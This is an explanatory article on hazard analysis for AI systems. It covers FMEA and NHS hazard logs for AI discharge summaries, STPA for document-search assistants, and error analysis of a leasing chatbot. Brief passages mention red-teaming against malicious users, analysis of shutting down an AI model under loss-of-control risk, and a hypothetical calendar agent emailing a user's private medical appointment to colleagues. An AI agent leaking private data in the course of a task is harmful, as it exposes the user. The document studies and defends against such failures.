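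A one-point disagreement also changes the RPN by a larger proportion at the bottom of a scale. If one reviewer raises the allergy's occurrence score from 1 to 2, its RPN doubles from 20 to 40, while lowering the repeated history's occurrence score from 5 to 4 reduces its RPN only from 20 to 16.

The team can instead put severity first, dealing with every failure that scores 5 for severity, whatever the product of its scores, and using the other scores to order the rest. This prevents the team from overlooking a fatal failure because its product is low. However, the team may spend months on severe but far-fetched failures before it addresses a common, moderately harmful one.

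Another reply is to replace the multiplication with a priority table, in which people decide in advance what rating each combination of scores gets. *UK Core Hazard Log*, a list of generic hazards in health software, includes the following table, in which a rating of 5 is unacceptable.

| Harm | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
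| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A table avoids the false arithmetic, but it doesn't necessarily rank the fatal failure first. Asgari and colleagues use the same five labels for harm, with one death as "major", several deaths as "catastrophic" and inconvenience to one patient as "minor". A single death with a very low likelihood therefore gets a 2, while a near-certain inconvenience to one patient gets a 3. This order is arguably defensible, since "very low" means a negligible chance, but a team that puts severity first would reverse it. The advantage of the table is that anyone can see this choice and dispute it.

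The RPN is probably good enough for deciding which of forty minor problems to look at first, but it is a poor basis for setting a cut-off below which a team does nothing, at least if any of the failures could kill a patient.

### Replacing guesses with measurements

The occurrence score is a guess in many analyses, but Asgari and colleagues show how to measure it. They used transcripts of mock GP consultations to test 18 set-ups, mostly different instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4, with 25 consultations in each. For each of the 450 notes, two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note with no support in the transcript was a hallucination, and a clinically relevant sentence missing from the note was an omission. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected,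 it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors, as a share of errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 25 notes, on average | 4.7 | 15.9 |

The two percentages in the second row are not directly comparable, because one is a share of what the notes contain and the other a share of everything said in the consultation. Counting errors per note avoids this problem. There were so many omissions that they produced more than three times as many major errors as hallucinations did, even though, as Asgari and colleagues rightly emphasise, a hallucination is much more likely to be major. A team that set its priorities by severity alone would therefore focus on hallucinations, the smaller source of major errors.

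Draper and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial products. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes. Every product made errors, and 83.8% of all errors were omissions. Doctors gave a severity of 4 or more to 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions, but omissions still made up 60% of the errors at that level because they were so much more common. The scribes did well on a headache with a clear diagnosis and much worse on a rash that needed more tests, so an average over easy cases would be misleading.

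The choice of unit can change a failure's likelihood score. The 84 major hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found affected 0.65% of the sentences in the notes, but could have affected as many as 19% of the notes. In the likelihood bands above, the first figure would count as "very low" and the second as "medium". For a discharge summary, the better unit is the whole document, because that is what a GP acts on.

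These rates don't transfer directly to a table for discharge summaries, because the consultations were short and staged, whereas a hospital record can cover weeks. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better. The averages also pool good and bad set-ups, apparently including one in which clinicians wrote the notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a product of this kind. They report that their best set-ups had lower error rates than those published for human note-takers. In their own comparison, however, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's, so whose notes were better depends on which kind of error matters more.

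The experiments also show why a team should score the possible failures again after changing the system. In one experiment, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 in an earlier set-up to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Rewriting the instructions worked much better. One revision cut major omissions from 24 to 10, and a series of revisions to another set-up cut them from 61 to none. But the researchers kept testing on the same consultations while they revised, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. And with only 25 notes, a test could find no bad notes even if the true rate were one in ten.

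Researchers can measure detectability too. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that marks possible omissions and unsupported sentences in AI-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians working without the tool caught 50.4% of the omissions, which are hard to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Clinicians using the tool caught 60.3% themselves, and its help raised the share covered to 79.0% without increasing reviewing time. If those figures hold up elsewhere, a doctor's signature is a much weaker safeguard than many hospitals may assume.

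Errors in the text of a summary can also be hard to spot. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, not outright inventions. The rare severe cases combined gaps in coverage with factual errors. An FMEA that lists each failure in its own row can underrate such combinations.

With measured rates, multiplication becomes legitimate, because the numbers are now shares of something. Suppose a hospital issues 1,000 summaries a month, 1% of the drafts omit an important allergy, and the doctors catch half of those. Then

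1,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 5

summaries a month go out with an allergy missing. The hospital can dispute the inputs, particularly whether doctors catch missing allergies as often as other omissions, but everybody knows what a 5 means. How bad each of the five would be remains a separate judgement.

### Hazard logs in the NHS

In England, health organisations keep a similar table called a hazard log. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the two standards behind it. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that use it. Under both, a clinical safety officer oversees the work. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations adopting an AI scribe to write their own hazard log, a monitoring plan and a safety case,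 which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. It also tells them to get the supplier's DCB0129 documents. Its examples of hazards include missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed outputs.

A row in the log usually describes the hazard, its possible effect on a patient, its causes and the controls already in place. It then gives a first risk rating from a table like the one above, any further measures, a second rating after those measures, and the person responsible for the remaining risk. This is close to FMEA's cycle of scoring, acting and scoring again, but each row starts from a danger to the patient instead of a failing step and has no score for detectability. The log lists a doctor's review of the draft as a control that lowers the likelihood of harm.

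That arrangement can cause confusion. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), from a company that trains people to use the standards, reports that organisations interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in very different ways. If one hospital rates the missing allergy assuming that nobody checks the draft, and another assumes that a doctor does, the same product will get two different initial ratings. The hospitals' logs should not be compared, even though both calculated their ratings correctly.

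Both standards were still current in late 2026, in versions from 2018, and NHS England had closed a consultation on revising them that September. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls the work legally required, but the review explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the present versions. A legal change in July 2025 replaced this with a duty to comply, and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. Revised standards will probably use both powers. In 11 focus groups held by NHS England in 2025, participants said that the standards did not properly cover AI and that the existing checks on compliance were insufficient.

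The hospital's own log matters more for products that fall outside medical device law. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (July 2026), a joint letter with the UK's medicines regulator, these include some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Products meant to support diagnosis or treatment are medical devices. In either case, the hospital is responsible for using the product safely, and clinicians must check what it writes before anyone relies on it for a patient's care.

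### A missing allergy, from table row to test

The invented allergy entry from the RPN table can illustrate how to turn a row into a test. The most dangerous version involves an allergy that the hospital discovers. A patient's GP probably knows if she has avoided penicillin since childhood, but if she first reacts to it on the ward, the discharge summary may be the only way the GP finds out.

| Column | Entry |
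|---|---|
| Failure mode | Summary omits a serious drug reaction that happened during the stay |
| Possible causes | The nurse's note did not fit into the model's input; the model treated the reaction as a passing event; an old letter says the patient has no allergies |
| Effect | The GP prescribes the drug again and the patient has a life-threatening reaction |
| First scores | Severity 5, occurrence 1, detectability 4 (RPN 20) |
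| Actions | Copy confirmed allergies from the record into a fixed box; show the ward doctor the record's allergy list beside the draft |
| Scores afterwards | Severity 5, occurrence 1, detectability 2 (RPN 10) |

The severity stays at 5 because an omission that gets through is as dangerous as before. The occurrence score cannot fall because it is already the lowest possible. If a 1 means "under 1%", a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year could leave the reaction out of almost 200 summaries without the score rising. Copying the allergy into a fixed box might prevent nearly all of these omissions, but the RPN would not fall, so the hospital needs a test that counts the omissions.

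For a test case, clinicians could write the record of a fictional patient who comes in with a chest infection. On the second day, a nurse notes that the patient's face swelled and she began to wheeze minutes after a dose of co-amoxiclav, which contains a type of penicillin. A doctor changes the antibiotic and adds the reaction to the patient's allergy list. Ten days of unrelated notes follow, and the file also includes an old letter with the words "no known drug allergies".

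The summary passes if it reports a serious reaction to co-amoxiclav or penicillin, says what happened, and does not also state that she has no allergies. A summary that only says she received co-amoxiclav and then switched to another antibiotic fails, even though it is accurate. The clinicians have to decide how to score borderline answers before they look at any output. For example, they might fail "allergic to antibiotics" because it would leave the GP unsure what is safe to prescribe.

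With only one case, a system could pass by listing a penicillin allergy on every summary, so the set also needs records where the right answer is different. In one, the patient has confirmed that she has no drug allergies. In another, specialists have tested an old allergy and ruled it out. In a third, nobody has recorded anything about allergies, and the summary should say so, because writing "none" would present missing information as confirmation that the patient has no allergies. Asgari and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their more successful instructions, where they told the model to always document whether drug allergies were present and to mark the status of a problem as unknown if the transcript did not give it.

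The hospital should run these cases through the complete system, because pasting the nurse's note straight into the model would skip the packing step, which might have dropped the note. If a summary fails, the hospital can check the trace to see whether the note reached the model, and then decide whether to fix the packing or the instructions. The number of cases the hospital needs, and how many failures it can accept, depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

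The ward doctors' review needs its own test. The hospital can remove the allergy from some drafts, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many of the omissions the doctors catch, with and without the allergy list beside the draft. These counts would replace the guess that detectability falls from 4 to 2. The doctors should know about the trial, and the drafts must be for fictional patients so that a missed omission cannot reach a real GP. Doctors who know about the trial will probably read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

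## A document-search assistant: finding unsafe actions in the whole system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to its causes, unlike FMEA, which starts from individual failures. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control, in which a person or software acts on something, gets feedback about it and has to keep it within limits. Harm can occur when a part breaks, but also when a working part acts on incorrect information about the situation.

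One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Such sensors also give a false signal when the legs unfold, but the software's requirements omitted this. The software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

A document-search assistant can fail in much the same way, because the person acting on its answer often cannot tell where the answer came from.

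### Six scenarios for document-search assistants

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) applies STPA to a RAG assistant for intelligence analysts. The slides, hosted by the US Systems Engineering Research Center, come from work by the research organisation MITRE to help the US Defense Department test generative AI. They use a fictional case, presented as business intelligence. A business development expert asks the assistant about competitors and industry trends, then uses the answers to advise a supervisor or brief senior leaders.

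Charnetzki and Pomales report that listing hazards from scratch was very difficult and slow, even for experts in AI and in the work itself. An assistant that accepts any question can go wrong in so many ways that it is hard to tell when the list is complete. Long lists also became repetitive and overwhelmed the managers and users who had to set priorities. Existing catalogues of AI risks helped little because they often described hazards in ways that testers could not turn into tests.

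They solved this with a general model of the activity that teams could reuse. A person enters a query, the assistant generates an output, the person acts on it, and harm may follow. The query may be a misuse of the system, which access controls and user training may stop. The output may be wrong, incomplete or overconfident, and source references may help the user notice. When the user acts, harm is less likely if they can correct or override the answer and have a sensible level of trust in it. To apply the model, a team diagrams its own work, marks the steps that the assistant performs, and traces how a hazard at each step could spread.

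Charnetzki and Pomales used this model to derive six scenarios, each with discussion questions. AI experts use the questions to rate the technical risk, and the people who do the work rate how badly each scenario would affect it. The ratings below are for the fictional case.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the work | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High | User testing; scores for answers, search and faithfulness to sources; model benchmarks |
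| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Red-teaming; model benchmarks |
| The user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | User testing |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User testing |
| Someone uses the system for an unauthorised purpose | Low | Moderate | Red-teaming |
| An innocent question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red-teaming; model benchmarks |

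The tests cover four levels: the model, a component such as the search, the whole assistant, and the assistant together with its users and safeguards. Because there are several levels, testers without access to the product's internals can still run some of the tests. For two of the scenarios, the plan offers only user testing, because a benchmark doesn't involve users who might trust an answer too much.

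Charnetzki and Pomales report no test results. Their case shows how an analysis leads to a test plan, but it provides no evidence that the plan finds more failures than another plan would.

### A superseded manual

The four steps of STPA are easier to follow in a smaller, invented case. Technicians at a company that services industrial pumps use an assistant to search the manufacturers' manuals. A technician who is closing up a pump asks what torque to use on the housing bolts, meaning how hard to tighten them. The assistant finds the 2019 manual and correctly quotes its figure of 85 newton metres. But a 2024 manual has replaced it for pumps built since then, including this one, which have thinner bolts and need only 60. Her screen doesn't show the manual's date, so she tightens the bolts to 85 and overstretches them, and some weeks later the pump sprays hot water.

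Every part of the system worked as intended. The search found a manual for the right pump model and the right bolts, the language model quoted it accurately, and the technician followed the instruction.

Analysts begin STPA by asking what the people affected by the system value, and then restate each value as a loss. The losses include injury to anyone near the pump, damage to the pump, and lost production at the customer's factory. A suitable hazard is a pump in service with its bolts tightened outside the specification for that pump. The hazard leads to a loss only in bad conditions, such as high pressure while somebody is standing nearby.

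Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a component in the hazard. If the company wrote "the search returns an old manual" as a hazard, it would be choosing a cause before looking for others. They also advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around whatever its designers can at least partly control. The system therefore includes how the company finds out about a revised manual, but not the manufacturer's decision about when to revise it.

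### Who acts on what

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what acts on each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The pump company's diagram would include at least these relationships.

| Who or what acts | On what | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents team | Manual library | Adds and withdraws manuals | Notices from manufacturers |
| Assistant | Technician | Gives a torque setting | None, unless she asks again |
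| Technician | Pump | Tightens the bolts | Click of the wrench; pressure test |
| Supervisor | Technician | Assigns and signs off jobs | Completed job sheet |

The diagram shows only that routes exist for instructions and feedback, not that anybody obeys the instructions or that the feedback is accurate. Some gaps are already visible. The documents team has no way of learning which manuals the assistant quotes. The wrench clicks at whatever torque the technician has set, whether 60 or 85, so the click does not show that the setting is correct. The supervisor sees a job sheet that says the technician tightened the bolts as instructed, which is true even if the instruction was wrong.

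Each person or program that acts also has what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, a set of beliefs about the current situation. The technician believes 85 is the right setting for this pump. STPA treats software the same way, so the analysts also have to ask what information the assistant has about the pump. It has only the model name, which is the same for old and new pumps.

### Four kinds of unsafe action

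In the third step, analysts take each action in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas divide these unsafe control actions into four kinds.

| Kind | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Not given | It gives no setting when the library has a manual that covers the pump |
| Wrongly given | It gives the 2019 setting when the pump dates from 2024 or later |
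| Mistimed or out of order | It gives the final setting before the instruction to tighten every bolt by hand |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Its instructions end after the first of three tightening stages |

The same action can be safe or unsafe depending on the circumstances. For example, a setting of 85 is correct for a pump built in 2020. Analysts should describe the real situation and leave mistaken beliefs for the next step. "When the assistant takes the old manual for the current one" would be a poor entry because it already assumes an explanation.

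Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but an analyst may still miss entries that belong in them. "Wrongly given", for example, is so broad that an analyst could overlook the case of a pump whose bolts have changed.

An entry stays in even when a safeguard exists. The supervisor might catch a wrong setting before signing the sheet, but analysts using STPA consider the worst case, in which the supervisor signs without checking the manual.

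### Why the assistant would give the old setting

The fourth step is to write scenarios that explain each unsafe action. In this example, the search ranks passages by how closely they match the question and ignores their dates. The technician asked about "housing bolts", the phrase in the 2019 manual, but the 2024 manual uses "casing fasteners". The documents team kept the old manual in the library because many customers still have older pumps. The technician had no feedback that could have corrected her belief.

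People can easily mistake missing feedback for human error. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although they were the same pedals used in the real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left this movement out, so pilots braked longer and harder. The best solution was to add the missing movement, though the university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots.

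Analysts also look for scenarios in which a correct action still leads to a bad result. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 60 newton metres, but the technician's wrench is marked in pound-feet. If she sets it to 60, she will apply about 81 newton metres, nearly as much as the old manual specified. A test that checked only the assistant's answer would count this as a success.

### The requirement and its test

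Analysts can turn an unsafe action into a requirement by prohibiting it. For the pump company, the requirement would be that the assistant must not give a torque setting from a manual that does not apply to the pump being serviced. Analysts deliberately leave open how to meet this requirement. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early because a better one may exist.

The technician would need a message that the manual does not cover her pump, which requires a record of which pumps each manual covers. Printing the manual's date beside the answer would help, but she could not tell from "2019" that a later manual exists, and many old manuals are still valid. Always using the newest manual would give the wrong setting for older pumps.

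The testers add both manuals to a copy of the library so that no working technician receives an answer from the test.

| Manuals in the library | Technician's pump | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2024 | Built in 2025 | 60 newton metres, citing the 2024 manual |
| 2019 and 2024 | Built in 2020 | 85 newton metres, citing the 2019 manual |
| 2019 and 2024 | Not stated | A request for the serial number |
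| 2019 only | Built in 2025 | No setting, with a warning that the library has no manual for this pump |

The two manuals must give different settings so that the testers can tell from the number which one the assistant used. At least some questions should use the old manual's wording, because otherwise the search might pick the new manual by luck. The company would also want to repeat the test with many pairs of manuals and several phrasings of each question.

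Two further tests cover the people in the diagram. The company could upload a revised manual in the usual way and measure how long the assistant keeps quoting the old one. It could also show technicians a set of answers that includes some from manuals that do not apply, and count how many answers they question with and without the on-screen warning.

### What a list of parts may miss

The parts of the pump company's assistant might score very well if measured separately, because the search returned a relevant passage and the answer was entirely faithful to it. Charnetzki and Pomales's plan also scores whether the answer is correct. That score would reveal the error if the test set contained a question on which the manuals disagree, with the expected answer taken from the correct manual. The analysis gives the company a reason to write that question.

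A slide from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assigns FMEA to systems that are "unreliable but not unsafe" and STPA to those that are "unsafe but not unreliable". The distinction is useful, but FMEA can also cover the second kind, since a team could easily write "search returns a superseded manual" in its table. However, FMEA prompts the team to ask how the search could fail, and a search that returns a relevant manual does not look like a failure. Comparing the two methods in practice would require evidence from real analyses.

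STPA can miss the old manual too. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024), Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, analysed an assistant that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions, including irrelevant search results, late answers, untrue answers and a person not checking the output. None mentions an order that a later one has replaced. An analyst could fit that case under "non-factual response", but most of the entries leave out the circumstances that make the action unsafe, and listing those circumstances would bring the replaced order to mind.

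Schulker's list was more useful for choosing measurements. Schulker matched each unsafe action to the losses and to published metrics, and found that some kinds of metric were irrelevant to the losses that mattered. Research on language models also offered no way to measure risks such as unauthorised access.

A real incident at Google closely resembles the pump example. A program there monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less. In 2021, the usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low. The program worked as designed and calculated a new allowance well below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anybody. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage.

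Google's engineers had given much more attention to how the program calculated allowances than to the usage figures it received. They report finding the same imbalance in other systems they have analysed with STPA. They required that the program not reduce an allowance below what the service currently needs, but most of the improvements they identified were in other parts of the system.

### Labour, expertise and the diagram

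The most common complaint about STPA is how much work it takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes a modified version, supported by language models, for software with machine-learning components. Developers of such software seldom look for hazards in advance. To keep an analysis manageable, Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards and adding detail later where needed.

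Each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time, which Google describes as a relatively small effort. Its engineers found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage, though Google does not say how many would ever have caused one. An analysis that Google considers a small effort may also be too expensive for the pump company.

A reusable model can reduce the work. In one of their discussion questions, Charnetzki and Pomales ask whether the system's data is "internally contradictory", which would lead the pump company almost directly to its two manuals. But a team may answer the prepared questions and look no further.

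STPA also takes skill, particularly in the fourth step, writing scenarios. In response to a complaint that this step feels ad hoc compared with finding unsafe actions, Thomas (2025), one of the handbook's two authors, offers a formal procedure. It is more repeatable and often catches flaws nobody knew about, but it adds rules and takes longer to teach. Google trains its own staff and, according to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), has analysed dozens of critical internal systems. Its engineers also adapt the method to make it more practical for commercial software, as they explain in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

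Another objection is that the analysis can only be as good as the diagram. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can start with an incomplete diagram, because the later steps help expose missing feedback and controls. They add that confusing an action with feedback rarely matters much. For example, the pump company might reasonably draw the torque setting as information for the technician instead of an instruction. Its analysts would then skip the setting in the third step, but they would reach it in the fourth, when they asked why she believed that 85 was right.

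This answer works well for a mislabelled arrow but less well for a missing person or team. If the company left the documents team out of its diagram, it might fix the search and never ask who tells the library that a manual has changed. Analysts who buy an assistant from a supplier may also not know what parts it has.

STPA also does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but a team with a hundred serious ones still has to decide which to test first. Charnetzki and Pomales added their technical risk rating to help with that decision, but the rating brings back some of the guesswork of an FMEA score.

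### From Codex to agents that use tools

One early hazard analysis of a language model examined Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which described Codex, included a short version of the analysis that cited Leveson's work. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full method. The method resembled the older system hazard analysis rather than STPA, and it combined a severity rating with a probability rating, much as an NHS hazard log does.

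Khlaaf and colleagues first measured what Codex could do, because a hazard analysis normally assumes analysts already know a system's abilities and limits. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it could not design a program that spanned several modules. They therefore rated it "improbable" that someone would use Codex to build a weapons system, although the harm would be catastrophic. They warned that this risk could grow as the model advanced, so the rating needs to be redone for each new model.

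They also defined four broad losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. One hazard was that a programmer whose code already contained a bug would get suggestions with more bugs. They rated this critical and probable, which is unacceptable on their scale. They expected controls such as security-checking software and better documentation to reduce the probability to "occasional", in which case senior managers would decide whether to accept the risk. They proposed red-teaming and human evaluation to check this forecast.

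Later studies applied STPA itself and covered more than the model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to cover how a company develops an AI system as well as how the system operates. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) analysed the use of language models in safety-critical engineering and found risks both in the tools and in how engineers interact with them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the four kinds of unsafe action to an engineer's command to shut down an AI model. The engineer might fail to give the command when the model stops responding, give it when the model is working normally, or give it too early or too late. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with hazard analysis, and identifies hazards such as a tool emailing a report with unresolved errors.

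*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by turning the requirements into rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues due to attend, mentioning the appointment. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email are each harmless alone.

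Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from the losses. Emails must leave out private details unless the user authorises them, and everyone invited must hear promptly about any change. Each requirement becomes a rule that a separate program would check before the agent uses a tool. The program would stop the agent from emailing private data to anyone who should not see it, and would require an email to each attendee after every change. If it could not determine whether something was private, it would ask the user.

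They tested the rules in a mathematical model of the agent, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the program would let the email through if the calendar marked the medical appointment as public.

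## A property-leasing assistant: finding failures by reading conversations

FMEA and STPA both depend on people thinking of failures in advance. Once a system has users, its developers can also read what it did, a method called error analysis. One well-known example involves an assistant from Nurture Boss, a company that serves managers of rental apartments. The assistant answers prospective tenants and residents by text message, web chat and phone. It looks up vacant apartments, books tours and passes some conversations to staff.

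Hamel Husain, an engineer who worked with Nurture Boss, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist, teach the method using the company's anonymised conversations. *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes the method as a way to find out what to measure before measuring anything. Husain and Shankar also sell a course on the subject, and much of the evidence that the method works comes from their accounts of their own clients.

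### Writing notes on conversations

A reviewer picks about 100 traces at random, marks each as pass or fail, and explains why in a free-form note. Husain demonstrated this in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025).

| What happened | Husain's note |
|---|---|
| A customer asked for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant said none was listed, couldn't say when one would be, and signed off politely. | "Should have handed off to a human" |
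| A customer split a message across several texts, and the assistant could not make sense of the pieces. | "Conversation flow is janky because of text message" |
| The assistant offered a virtual tour to a customer, but the property has no virtual tours. | "Offered virtual tour" |
| A resident asked about apartments and a repair, and the assistant transferred the call without warning. | "Did not confirm call transfer with user" |

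The assistant's answer about the study was accurate, and many reviewers would pass it. Husain failed it because property managers use the assistant partly to win tenants, and an employee could have followed up. The virtual tour is harder to catch because nothing in the conversation shows that it doesn't exist. Shankar was willing to bet that ChatGPT would find no error in that trace. Part of the obstacle is missing information, so a model with a list of what each property offers might do better.

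For this reason, Husain and Shankar want the reviewer to be someone who knows the business, and in a small company they prefer one person to a committee. Larger organisations may need several reviewers, who should then measure how often they agree. According to Husain's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025), Nurture Boss's founder built a simple viewer, and the developers at first divided the conversations among themselves instead of relying on one reviewer. A single reviewer is quicker and more consistent, but may repeatedly overlook the same things.

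The reviewer writes down only the first thing that went wrong in a conversation, then moves on. An early mistake often causes later ones, and listing them all would take much longer. But the notes then undercount failures that tend to come late in a conversation. If the assistant misreads a split message and then books the wrong day, the reviewer notes only the misreading. The wrong bookings may become visible only after the developers fix the problem with split messages, so the developers need to read a new sample then.

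A team without users can write its own inputs. In *Error analysis to find failure modes*, a participant's notes on the course, Strick van Linschoten (2025) describes choosing at least three ways in which conversations differ, such as the customer's situation, the feature they need and how clearly they write. The team makes about 50 combinations, discards the ones that make no sense, and turns the rest into 100 realistic messages. For the leasing assistant, one combination might be a current resident who wants to reschedule a repair and writes in fragments. These messages cover only the kinds of customer the team thought of.

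### From notes to decisions

The reviewer next groups the notes into failure modes. A language model can draft the categories, but Husain rejected some, such as "capability limitations", which was too broad to show what needed fixing. His own list included problems with scheduling tours, handing over to staff, formatting, the flow of conversation, and follow-ups that the assistant promised but didn't make. A model can then assign each note to a category. Shankar adds a "none of the above" option, because any notes placed there show that the list is incomplete.

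The reviewer then counts the issues in each category. In the podcast demonstration, conversation flow accounted for 17 issues. In the field guide's account of Nurture Boss, conversation flow, failures to hand over to staff, and trouble with rescheduling together made up over 60% of all problems. The founder paused evaluation because his team needed several weeks to fix the problems it had already found.

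The count helps to set priorities, but Husain notes that a less common failure may deserve attention first if it is bad enough. The team then decides how to handle each category, and some need only a fix. If nobody told the model how to format its replies, a developer can add the instruction and perhaps never write a test. Where a clear rule defines success, a few lines of code can check every conversation, for instance by confirming that a tour date is not in the past. Husain suggests an LLM judge for questions that take judgement, such as whether the assistant should have handed a customer to an employee. Judges take work to build and check, so a team can reasonably leave a rare, harmless failure alone.

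Husain and Shankar also suggest a quick way to narrow down the cause of a failure in a long conversation. If the assistant gives the wrong pet policy in its fourth reply, the developer asks about pets in a new conversation. If the answer is still wrong, the likely cause is the search or the documents; otherwise, the assistant lost track of something the customer said earlier in the original conversation.

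Nurture Boss's clearest improvement was in how its assistant handled dates. When customers asked for a tour "two weeks from now", the assistant would suggest random dates, some of them in past years. The developers sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. Husain does not say how many conversations these figures are based on, or whether the developers measured the 95% on new conversations.

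### Why not start with a helpfulness score?

Many evaluation products come with ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence or toxicity. Husain has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while users still struggled with basic tasks. A judge that graded helpfulness might well reward the leasing assistant for offering a virtual tour that doesn't exist, because the offer sounds helpful.

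Developers also can't do much with a general score. In *Evals* (2024), notes from a session with the developer of a text-message service for unpaid carers, Husain says nobody knows whether a rise from 3.72 to 4.2 means the system is better. In an illustrative note from the same session, the assistant suggested respite care without acknowledging that the subject had come up the week before. A developer reading that note would know to look at the assistant's memory.

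Metrics designed for a particular product can mislead too. A recruitment platform used AI to draft emails to job candidates and measured how much recruiters edited the drafts, assuming that fewer edits meant better drafts. When Husain and the company read examples, they found that many recruiters were not native English speakers and were adding mistakes to the drafts. Hiring managers preferred the less-edited versions.

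Ready-made scores can still help a reviewer choose what to read. Husain and Shankar suggest sorting conversations by a score and reading the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which may reveal failures the score was not designed to detect.

*Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives similar advice. Software that reads invoices, for example, could get the due date, amount or currency wrong, or confuse the payer's address with the biller's. Because so many errors are possible, the letter recommends building a prototype and examining its outputs before choosing an error measure.

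This evidence all comes from practitioners' experience, and none of it compares teams that started by reading conversations with similar teams that started with scores. The argument for reading first is also weaker when the measures come from a careful analysis of the particular system. The pump company's rule about torque settings, for example, was specific enough to test before any technician had asked a question.

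### Criteria that change during grading

Reading first also helps because people often do not know exactly what they want until they see outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in nine practitioners who built language-model products (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The participants used a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to grade outputs as good or bad, and then chose automatic checks that matched their grades. In the task they were given, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to name and describe up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

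Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria or reinterpret existing ones as they graded. Two began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. One participant thought the hashtag rule ruled out naming Nike if the tweet said "#Nike", while another only wanted the symbol removed. A third kept giving bad grades to outputs that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

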